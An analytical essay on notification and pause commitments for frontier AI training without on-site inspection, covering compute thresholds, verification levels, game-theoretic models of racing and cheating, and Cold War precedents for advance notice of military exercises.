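# Notification and pause commitments for frontier AI training without inspection

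## What notification and pause commitments are, and what inspection adds

A notification commitment for AI training is a promise to tell others about a large training run before it starts. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. A pause commitment, also called a moratorium, is a promise not to carry out such runs for a stated time or until a stated condition holds. States can exchange these promises, and so can companies. Neither promise has to include inspections, so both are easier to agree on than a treaty that does. But without inspections, it is doubtful that a rival can rely on them.

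Suppose the United States and China made such promises to each other. This example is hypothetical. The two governments agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but that is not a promise about training. In the example, a company in each country owns a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and plans to start training its next model in the spring. The governments could agree to notify each other thirty days before any run above a set size, or they could agree that no run of that size will start before the autumn. Under either agreement, neither government may enter the other's data centres. In May, satellite images show one of the two sites giving off heat as if every chip were busy, and no notice has arrived. The heat could come from training a new model or from answering customers'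 questions with an old one.

### Training runs and their size

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, each time it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding good outputs, testing and repeating until it meets their specifications. Using the finished model is called inference.

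Pre-training has the clearest beginning of these stages, so it is the natural one to announce or postpone. The start and end of post-training are harder to identify, because developers alternate it with testing and often keep updating a model after release.

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip.) The total follows from four quantities:

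training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds

If each of the invented site's 100,000 chips has a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days. A developer can therefore use fewer chips and train for longer, whether it is keeping its commitments or cheating.

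An agreement or a law sets a threshold for training compute, and a run above it is a covered run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so the EU threshold is already well below the frontier.

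One reason to count operations, even though the worry is about what a model can do, is that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add compute, and its abilities tend to grow. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds practical reasons: compute is easy to quantify, outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and few firms make the chips. A developer also knows the planned size of a run before it starts, whereas a test of dangerous abilities requires a model to test. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as a trigger for early intervention, while conceding that it is an indirect proxy for risk.

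Training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Better algorithms reach a given ability with less compute each year. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can keep a capable model below the threshold altogether, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Extra compute at inference can also raise capability. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when its user applies ten thousand times more compute to each answer. He notes that many such techniques hit a plateau, so the example shows only what is possible. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds still serve as a first screen but govern nothing that happens after training. A state could therefore comply fully with a pause and still gain capability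 from post-training and inference, which have supplied a growing share of recent improvements.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays OpenAI's figures, in which the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. A perplexity limit would track a model's quality more closely than a count of operations does. It would also be much harder to check from outside, because OpenAI measured perplexity on held-out text from its own internal code, and a low perplexity produces no physical sign like the heat from a hundred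 thousand busy chips.

### What each promise forbids, and how each fails

Notification is a confidence-building measure that permits an activity but keeps it from coming as a surprise. Such measures reduce fear and misreading without limiting what either side may have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likewise distinguishes these measures, which work through transparency and cooperation, from traditional arms control, which works through agreed limits and reductions. A useful notification agreement must specify the size of training run that triggers a notice, how far in advance the notice must arrive, and what it must contain. A bare notice might give only a date and a planned number of operations.

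A pause temporarily forbids the activity. It also needs a threshold, and it must end on a set date or when a condition is met, such as the next model passing a safety test. Companies can also impose a pause on themselves, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January.

Notification and pause commitments fail in different ways. A developer breaks a notification commitment by giving no notice or a false one, for example by announcing a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and letting it grow to five times that. Some failures will be innocent, such as when a team extends a run that began just under the threshold. The other side may be startled, but the commitment never stopped it from training its own models.

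A pause fails if one party secretly continues training, because the party that honours it then falls behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason states may refuse to limit themselves at all, since one-sided restraint can leave a state strategically weaker and still exposed to the hazards of the other side's unsafe systems. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, goes further and argues that a freeze collapses as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, whereas a crisis channel serves each side whatever the other does. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that an inspector can examine a cascade of centrifuges but nobody can inspect a model in the same way. He is right about models, but a promise about training runs concerns chips,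 buildings and electricity, which are more like centrifuges than he allows.

A pause commitment also gives violators a reason to make their training harder to detect. A developer with nothing to hide trains where it is cheapest, in a few very large data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a ban would give a violator reason to spread the work over many smaller sites, even though this would be less efficient. A notification commitment mostly does not create this motive, because developers have little reason to scatter a run that anyone may lawfully carry out.

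### Four levels of checking

Verification covers all the means by which one party judges whether another keeps its commitments. Inspection is the most intrusive of these means.

| Level | What the other side relies on | Counts as "without inspection"? |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | The promise itself | Yes |
| National technical means | Its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence | Yes |
| Supplied data | Notices, chip inventories or power records from the promising party | Yes, as long as nobody audits them |
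| Inspection | Access to sites, equipment or records, for itself or for a body it trusts | No |

National technical means are attractive because they need no permission. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among six possible layers of verification and note that a state may be able to carry it out alone. But they also note that it is adversarial, that its effectiveness is uncertain, and that third parties have difficulty confirming a spy agency's claims. They warn that learning what happens inside a data centre is much harder than locating it. The satellite image in the invented case locates a data centre but doesn't show what happens inside.

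Data supplied by the owner, such as a record of which jobs ran on which chips, can help explain the heat. A notice is itself supplied data, so every notification agreement includes some data of this kind. Its weakness is that the party supplying it has a reason to lie.

Inspection lets someone check the record, and it doesn't require sending foreign inspectors into the data center. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this as a precedent for AI. A camera or power meter inside the site counts as inspection because the host has to let it in, but a thermal image taken from orbit doesn't count because it needs no permission from the host.

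Scher and Thiergart describe a simple version of inspection for AI sites that would need no new technology. The host declares its data centres, and inspectors visit them, count a random sample of chips and install cameras so that the chips cannot leave unseen. This establishes where the chips are. To check what the chips are doing, they describe compute accounting, in which the owner logs every job and the inspector re-runs some of them on computers that both sides trust. The owner and inspector then work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run.

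At the invented site, a 29-day run would take up about 16 percent of capacity over a six-month pause. The accounts must therefore explain more than 84 percent of all chip time to rule the run out, and more still if the owner could split it among several sites. If nobody audits the logs, whoever writes them can enter any percentage.

Inspection covers only the sites that inspectors know about. To detect secret sites, Scher and Thiergart put more trust in tracking chips from the factory onwards than in searching for buildings. Most of the finer techniques in their survey still needed years of development when they wrote it. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a determined state could probably get round monitoring devices in or beside the chips until research on these techniques made substantial progress. For now, inspection can therefore check a commitment only in part.

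### Why rivals keep inspectors out

An AI data centre holds several kinds of secret, and the information that would prove good conduct can also help a competitor. The most valuable secret is the model's weights, which take hundreds of millions of dollars in chips, data and engineering to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival who stole them could wipe out years of technological advantage and strip away the model's safeguards. The rival would need only an adequate set of chips to run them, whereas a stolen centrifuge still has to be installed and supplied with uranium.

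Developers guard their methods almost as closely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic said it delayed its run partly to protect the weights from theft, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described highly restricted computing clusters that make the company's model designs harder to steal. A company that keeps most of its own staff away from a cluster will be reluctant to admit a foreign official.

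Military work is another reason to object to inspection. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with prominent AI companies to build applications on frontier models, so the same model may serve both online shoppers and a targeting system, and both uses may run in the same data hall. The draft superintelligence agreement tries to accommodate this with less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive facilities. That might make inspection acceptable to a defence ministry, but it would also reduce direct access at the sites where a hidden training run would have the strongest official protection.

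Different types of government resisted inspection long before AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. AI companies and their governments have both national security and commercial reasons to refuse inspection. Methods that would let an inspector confirm a claim without seeing the secrets behind it may one day weaken these objections. Until then, rivals could realistically exchange only promises without inspection.

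### What would make such a promise worth having

Whether it is depends on whether anyone would see a breach, whether they would see it in time, and how much the violator would gain. These factors trade off against each other. In the invented case, a violator with 100,000 chips finishes in about a month, leaving a large trace for a short time. A violator with 10,000 chips leaves a far smaller trace but needs more than nine months, during which a defector or a careless message could reveal the run.

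Detection is "in time" if it prevents breakout, the arms controllers' term for a move from compliance to a prohibited advantage that is too fast for the other side to answer. A pause guards against breakout if the other side can detect a run and respond in less time than the violator needs to train the model, refine it and put it to use. If analysts take three months to agree on what a month of heat meant, the model will be finished by the time they identify the run.

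The gain from a hidden run depends on how close the competitors are. Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the major Chinese ones. On his figures, a hidden run that gained three months could reorder the American companies, but it would only narrow the gap between the two countries, not close it. A violator gains far less by failing to give notice, because the run was lawful anyway and only the surprise is gained. Detection good enough for a notification agreement may therefore be much too weak for a pause.

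## Theory: when states keep promises that cannot be checked

After two governments agree to pause, each must decide every day whether to stay paused or secretly resume training. The better choice depends mostly on how much a government would gain by training while the other stays paused. The two games below differ in only one payoff. The payoffs are illustrative and are shown for one government.

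| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| It trains while the other pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Both train | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while the other trains | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by training whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both train and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both paused. In the stag hunt, a government prefers to pause if the other does, so a mutual pause is stable. A mutual race is also stable, because neither government wants to pause alone. With these payoffs, a government does better by pausing if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to pause. If being left behind is worth −4 instead of 0, that threshold rises to about 83 percent.

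Some company leaders describe their position as a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

### What decides which game it is

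*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work, or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how much harm a state would suffer from losing control of such a system, relative to the value of winning safely. When that harm is small and the two states are nearly level, both race. When it is larger, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. When it is larger still, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another case, a frontrunner confident of winning pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize for the winner and more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence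 both make a stable pause more likely.

The relevant cost is the one governments perceive, which has to come from outside the model. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that this perceived cost is rising, but they concede that the room for a moratorium still looks limited. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

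A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives the exact boundaries between the games. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, expressed as a fraction of that top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety, so it is milder than a pause.

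The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting mutual pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of their starting profit if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. If a firm with a small lead slows down alone until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, it earns 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing throughout. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would rather stop.

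Below the lower boundary, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, because a disaster costs it only its own profits and the rest of the world bears the other losses. The game there is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms have no reason to want a pause, verified or not. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the wider losses.

Real people's restraint also seems to depend on what others do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development even when it exposed them to substantial private risk. Their choices followed their rivals' behaviour and their own early moves, while their measured attitude to risk predicted little. An idealised game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that fear of the technology alone will not produce restraint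 if a rival appears to be continuing development.

### How likely detection has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise holds only if breaking it costs something later. Suppose a government considers training in secret during a pause. Let B be its gain if nobody ever finds out, and b the smaller gain it keeps if the other side does find out. Let V be the value of the future cooperation it then loses, and p the chance of detection. Compared with keeping the pause, a breach is worth on average

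(1 − p) × B + p × (b − V)

Keeping the pause pays when this comes to zero or less. Rearranged, the condition is

p ≥ B / (B − b + V)

If B = 10, b = 2 and V = 12, the other side must have at least a 10/20, or 50 percent, chance of detecting the breach. If future cooperation is worth more, with V = 32, a 10/40, or 25 percent, chance is enough. These numbers and the others in the table are illustrative, not estimates of real detection chances or gains.

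| Case | B | b | V | Lowest sufficient p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt detection, modest future | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Prompt detection, valuable future | 10 | 2 | 32 | 0.25 |
| Late detection, modest future | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0.71 |
| A lead that survives detection | 40 | 32 | 32 | 1.00 |
| Undeclared run under a notification agreement | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 |

The fourth row matters most. Once b reaches V, the fraction's denominator is no larger than its numerator, so any chance of detection short of certainty is too low. If b exceeds V, even certain detection fails, because the violator gains more from an open breach than it loses when cooperation ends. This happens when the first-mover advantage is lasting. A government that believes the first to train a certain model will stay ahead permanently has no reason to preserve the other side's goodwill.

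In the last row B is small because the violator gains only surprise. Less cooperation is at stake too, so the comparison depends on how much each shrinks. If V fell to 1 in that row, the required chance would be 50 percent, the same as for the pause in the first row.

Late detection raises b, the gain from a breach. A violator caught in its first week has gained almost nothing, whereas one caught after the model is finished keeps the model. The violator loses V, the value of continued cooperation, only if the other side would respond to the breach. A government that kept pausing after it discovered a breach, perhaps because it feared the technology, would leave the violator with nothing to lose. V also shrinks over time in a pause with a fixed end date. In the final week hardly any cooperation remains to be lost, unless the two sides expect to renew the pause or have other dealings that depend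 on it.

False alarms raise the required probability of detection further. If an honest government has a chance f of being wrongly accused and losing V anyway, it gains less from being honest, and the condition becomes p ≥ (B + fV) / (B − b + V). With f at 10 percent, the thresholds in the first two rows of the table rise from 0.50 to 0.56 and from 0.25 to 0.33. An analyst who treats every hot data centre as a breach therefore weakens governments' incentive to keep the pause.

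Fudenberg and Koh study delay by extending their pacing model so that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed lag until it deploys the result. At high risk, pacing survives any lag, and at low risk it survives none. In between, it survives only up to a critical lag, because a longer one lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. With the parameters given earlier and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a critical lag of 0.61, where one unit is the time in which a racing firm would multiply its profit about sevenfold if its rival stood still. At a hazard of 0.6, the critical lag drops to 0.09. Rivals who think the race is only moderately dangerous must therefore see each other's work much sooner than rivals who think it is very dangerous.

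### Why states do not simply allow more checking

If p is too low, the obvious remedy is to let the other side look. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states seldom do. In its model, one state may arm, and the other can respond with force, sanctions or weapons of its own. They can make a "closed" deal, which the second state monitors only with its own intelligence, or an "open" one, in which the first state cooperates by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting information.

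A closed deal works if and only if unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. In this fuller version of the detection condition, the deal's surplus, weighted by the chance that cheating comes to light, must be at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus its cost. Cheating can come to light in the model either because monitoring detects the effort to arm or because the effort succeeds and everyone learns of the new weapon. The second route rests on the assumption that a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. A government with a secretly trained model might prefer to use it quietly, for research or for breaking into networks, and the second route to detection would then be missing.

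When unilateral monitoring is not enough, a deal can provide the additional access needed, but that access also exposes other information. The deal must be transparent enough to deter cheating, but not so transparent that the monitoring state can exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more transparency than is safe.

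A state may obstruct inspections even after it has stopped the activity they are meant to detect, as Iraq did in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for guarding Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Access could have cleared Iraq of the suspicion that its weapons programmes were still running, but it would also have exposed how Saddam was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. An AI data centre that hosts both commercial training and military work could put its government in a similar position.

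Coe and Vaynman also argue that states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation, if monitoring had no security cost. This seems to contradict the fourth row of the table above. With perfect monitoring, the other side would detect cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so the cheater would gain nothing from having signed. In the terms used here, instant detection reduces b to zero. That is reasonable if the other side has kept its forces ready. In an AI pause, though, the honest side may have lent out its chips and moved its engineers to other work. The violator's lead then includes the time the honest side needs to restart.

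They suggest three things that could ease the trade-off: a third party that reports only whether a state complied, better sensors for unilateral monitoring, and more open societies, which are easier to watch. The first works only if states trust the third party, and they can't always do so. The United States, for example, reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

### What makes a technology hard to control

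The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts 24 weapons technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely a technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much else an inspector would learn.

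| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | States avoid or restrict inspections: warships |
| Hard to distinguish | States accept intrusive inspections: nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

In the dead zone, a deal needs inspectors, but states cannot accept them. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements there. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, because its purpose depends on code that no state will show and the technology is spreading into many other uses. They advise regulating behaviour instead of capability, while accepting that states can then respond only after the damage is done.

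This pessimism applies less directly to training runs than it first appears. A pause on all runs above a threshold covers civilian and military models alike, so nobody has to tell them apart. Observers instead have to distinguish training from inference, which means determining how a data centre is being used. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote on the 1920s and 1930s that a ban on making any mechanised vehicle, civilian or military, would have been easier to check than a ban on tanks, but would have sacrificed the vehicles' value to the economy. A general pause on large runs has the same advantage and the same drawback. It does not solve the problem of integration, however, because an inspector checking for training would still be inside a building that holds many other people's secrets.

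Distinguishability can also change. The two papers give different reasons why the superpowers failed to freeze their missiles in 1964 but succeeded in limiting them in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the missiles' move from launch pads that resembled those of the space programme into distinctive silos. On the second account, states can make their activities easier for outsiders to distinguish by arranging them differently. For AI, states might confine large training runs to a few declared sites that do no other work, so that heat from one of those sites would indicate training and little else.

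### How better monitoring can narrow agreement

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better technology can worsen the trade-off over time. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare all training runs above a threshold in advance and submit them to monitoring. The records that prove compliance also contain other information. A series of summary reports on chip use can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages can show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images, hiring data and publications, even a narrow report may reveal a development schedule. The state that hands over the data also has to worry about what better AI systems will extract from it in ten years.

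From there Daley describes a feedback loop:

1. A state fears espionage and restricts the data it provides.
2. The other side is left less certain that it is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which brings back the fear of espionage.

The third step depends on a political judgment about how much doubt is tolerable, so no instrument can settle it. The same was true of the 1963 dispute over the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be technically separated from everything else and the inspected state can verify what the other side collected and kept. He considers it conjecture that this could work for frontier computing against a hostile state.

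The steps in the loop are plausible, but the effect has not been measured, and some historical examples point the other way. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made missile limits possible because they improved unilateral monitoring without requiring anyone to hand anything over. Later, a sensor that showed only whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type helped make inspections acceptable. Better monitoring therefore seems to reduce what states will agree to mainly when it extracts more information from data that a state has agreed to supply and cannot filter. For promises without inspection, the risk lies in supplying power records and chip inventories, which reveal much more than a bare notice.

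### The case for reciprocal warning

Daley argues that two rivals who cannot agree on limits may still want to warn each other, which he calls reciprocal warning. A government that discovers a rival's huge, unannounced training run may respond with an expensive emergency programme. Daley thinks warning is plausibly worthwhile when both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a long monopoly, and such emergency programmes would cost more than concealment is worth.

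If a leader believes that a large enough lead would be durable and decisive, it will either refuse to sign a notification commitment or send notices that omit the run that matters. Warning the laggard would give it time to respond, which would weaken the leader's advantage. The laggard would gladly accept the commitment for the same reason. This winner-takes-all view of AI also defeats a pause, because it raises b above V.

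Daley asserts these conditions without testing them. The second is the hardest to judge from outside, and a government may change its mind about it. A leading state that willingly exchanged notices while its lead gave it a few months' advantage could stop when its own researchers reported that the next model would speed up the development of all later ones.

### When knowing a rival's progress lowers risk

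Notices reveal something about progress, which is helpful in some race models and harmful in others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known race model in 2016. In it, several teams each choose once how much safety to adopt. Safety slows a team down. The team with the most capability after that slowdown wins, and a disaster is more likely if the winner chose less safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) lists the three versions they solved: teams know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know everyone's. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the result, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. A leader who can see a rival close behind knows how much safety to give up to stay ahead, and the rival makes the same calculation.

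Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied races between players of unequal capability who are unsure of each other's strength. They found that making capabilities public usually lowers risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports their exception, which is a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. This is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors assumed. Where luck, talent and chips also affect who wins, cutting corners helps less, and a team that knows its position in the race has less reason to cut them out of fear.

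The effect of a notice therefore depends on how much a developer could gain by skimping on safety once it knew how capable its rivals were. AI companies are close enough in capability to make the exception worrying, but nobody has shown that skipping safety tests nearly guarantees a win. Both models also deal with information about rivals' capabilities, whereas a pause depends on knowing whether rivals have stopped training.

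In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms develops until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If detection is very slow, the firms can race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its own stop to prompt a response in time. If detection is fast, every race ends, but each firm would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

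They then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and more transparency can do harm. If detection is somewhat faster, a firm loses little by waiting for proof before it stops, which rules out the outcome in which both stop immediately. That outcome becomes possible again only if detection is faster still. A modest improvement in satellite coverage could therefore make a pause harder to begin, though easier to keep.

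These results support notices that report what a developer is doing but not how good its models are. Knowing the start date and size of a run helps a rival avoid being surprised. A rival that also knew test scores and forecasts of ability could judge how much safety to sacrifice.

### What makes an unverified promise believable

A government wants its rival to stop training whether it means to keep its own pause or cheat. It will therefore announce a pause either way, and the rival cannot tell from the announcement which it intends. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Hassabis's and Amodei's statements in January 2026 are cheap talk even if they were sincere, because an insincere executive could have given the same answers without losing anything.

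An act can show that a government is honest if a cheat would lose more by it than an honest government would. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to an honest government and 14 to a cheat, which will train while its rival waits. If each would lose 5 by the act, both would do it, and the rival could not tell them apart. If the honest government would lose 5 and the cheat 20, only the honest government would do it.

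The owner of the invented site with 100,000 chips could switch the whole site off, which a thermal satellite would confirm. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, six idle months would cost about $880 million. But a cheat with a second, hidden site would lose the same amount as an honest owner, so the shutdown would be evidence about that site only. Leasing the chips to foreign customers for the length of the pause would be cheaper and more convincing, because an honest owner would collect the rent, a cheat would lose the machines it meant to train on, and the customers would complain if their capacity disappeared.

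A government can also make its own promise harder to break. It could make large training runs a crime for the duration of the pause and protect employees who report one. These laws would penalize only a violator, provided the courts and the press are independent enough to act against the state's own projects. The legal form of the international agreement seems to matter less. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that it has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds, and that states comply mainly because they fear a response in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Domestic institutions made democracies somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent had cheated, but Morrow still found unilateral restraint rare.

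Lamberth and Scharre note that formal agreements also help states coordinate and make clear what each expects of the other, which is most of what a stag hunt requires. Before ratifying the 1925 ban on poison gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop being binding if any one country broke it. A state that makes such a declaration does not prove its good faith, but it tells the others that a breach will end the agreement, which makes the loss of V more credible. A notice of a training run is cheap talk too, but it contains a prediction that satellite observations can later contradict. A government whose notices match the heat signatures for several years builds up a record that it would lose by lying.

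The most convincing acts are hard to reverse, which also makes it harder to respond if the other side breaks its promise. In *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stops can never restart, so a rival that learns of the stop knows it is permanent. A real developer can resume training within days if its chips are still in place. Dispersing the chips or giving up its power contracts would make its pause more believable, but it would then need months to respond to a breach. That delay would raise b for the rival. If b rose from 2 to 8 in the first worked example, the chance of detection needed to keep the rival honest would rise from 50 to 71 percent.

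## The historical record of advance notification

Since the 1970s, rival states have promised to tell each other about military exercises, missile launches, nuclear sites and biological research. Most of these promises included no right of inspection, so they are the nearest precedents for notification of AI training runs. Some have lasted for decades, through wars and the end of other treaties. Under others, states made false statements that went undetected for years.

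### Military exercises in Europe

In Cold War Europe, an army preparing to invade could look much like an army on exercise. According to a NATO paper, the Western allies worried about Soviet military pressure on other European states and about ambiguity in what Soviet forces were doing.

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) agreed to notify each other at least 21 days before any military manoeuvre exceeding 25,000 troops. A notice had to give the purpose, area and dates of the exercise, the states taking part, and the type and number of forces. A state that arranged a manoeuvre at shorter notice had to announce it as early as it could. In the Soviet Union, the rule applied only within 250 kilometres of the European frontiers. Notification was voluntary, the host state decided whether to invite observers, and no state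 had a right to inspect.

Between 1975 and 1986, states announced 72 of these large manoeuvres, and foreign observers attended 47 of them under narrow restrictions. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, gives these figures in an article for the OSCE, the CSCE's successor. States also voluntarily announced 53 smaller exercises. Richter nevertheless calls the implementation limited and selective. NATO countries invited observers to most of their major manoeuvres, but by 1984 the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had not invited NATO observers to any of its own for five years, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1984).

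Even a voluntary notice could have a political purpose. Unredacted (2014), a blog about declassified documents, published a secret American cable about two exercises that the Soviet Union had announced. The cable's drafters suspected that both might have involved well under 25,000 troops, the threshold for mandatory notice, and that Moscow might have announced them to improve its compliance record.

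The system's worst failure came in September 1981, when the Soviet Union held the Zapad 81 exercise while pressing Poland's government to suppress the Solidarity trade union. According to the British government's account in Hansard (1982), Moscow gave notice only in the most general terms, invited no observers and did not answer Western requests for more detail. Soviet press reports suggested that about 100,000 troops took part, so Moscow was not trying to hide the exercise. Richard Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* (1998) describes the Soviet exercises near Poland's borders that year as an obvious attempt to intimidate Polish reformers. A full and reassuring notice would have worked against that aim. The system survived the episode, and a year later the Warsaw Pact announced its Shield 82 manoeuvre in Bulgaria the full 21 days ahead, as NATO (1982) recorded.

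Critics of the Helsinki rules also worried that they could create false confidence. An attacker could announce an exercise, even invite observers, and use it as cover for a surprise attack. Darilek argues that this worry grew after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the pressure on Poland, and that the Helsinki rules could not address it because they lacked verification, binding force and agreed definitions. The Stockholm Document of 1986 was meant to supply all three.

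| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from European frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | At the host's choice | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country |
| Exercises above 40,000 troops | No extra rule | Banned unless in the annual calendar |
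| Exercises above 75,000 troops | No extra rule | Banned unless announced two calendar years ahead |

The rule for 40,000 troops requires each state to send its calendar for the following year by 15 November, so an exercise in early January needed only about seven weeks' warning. Summaries often describe the rule as requiring a year's notice.

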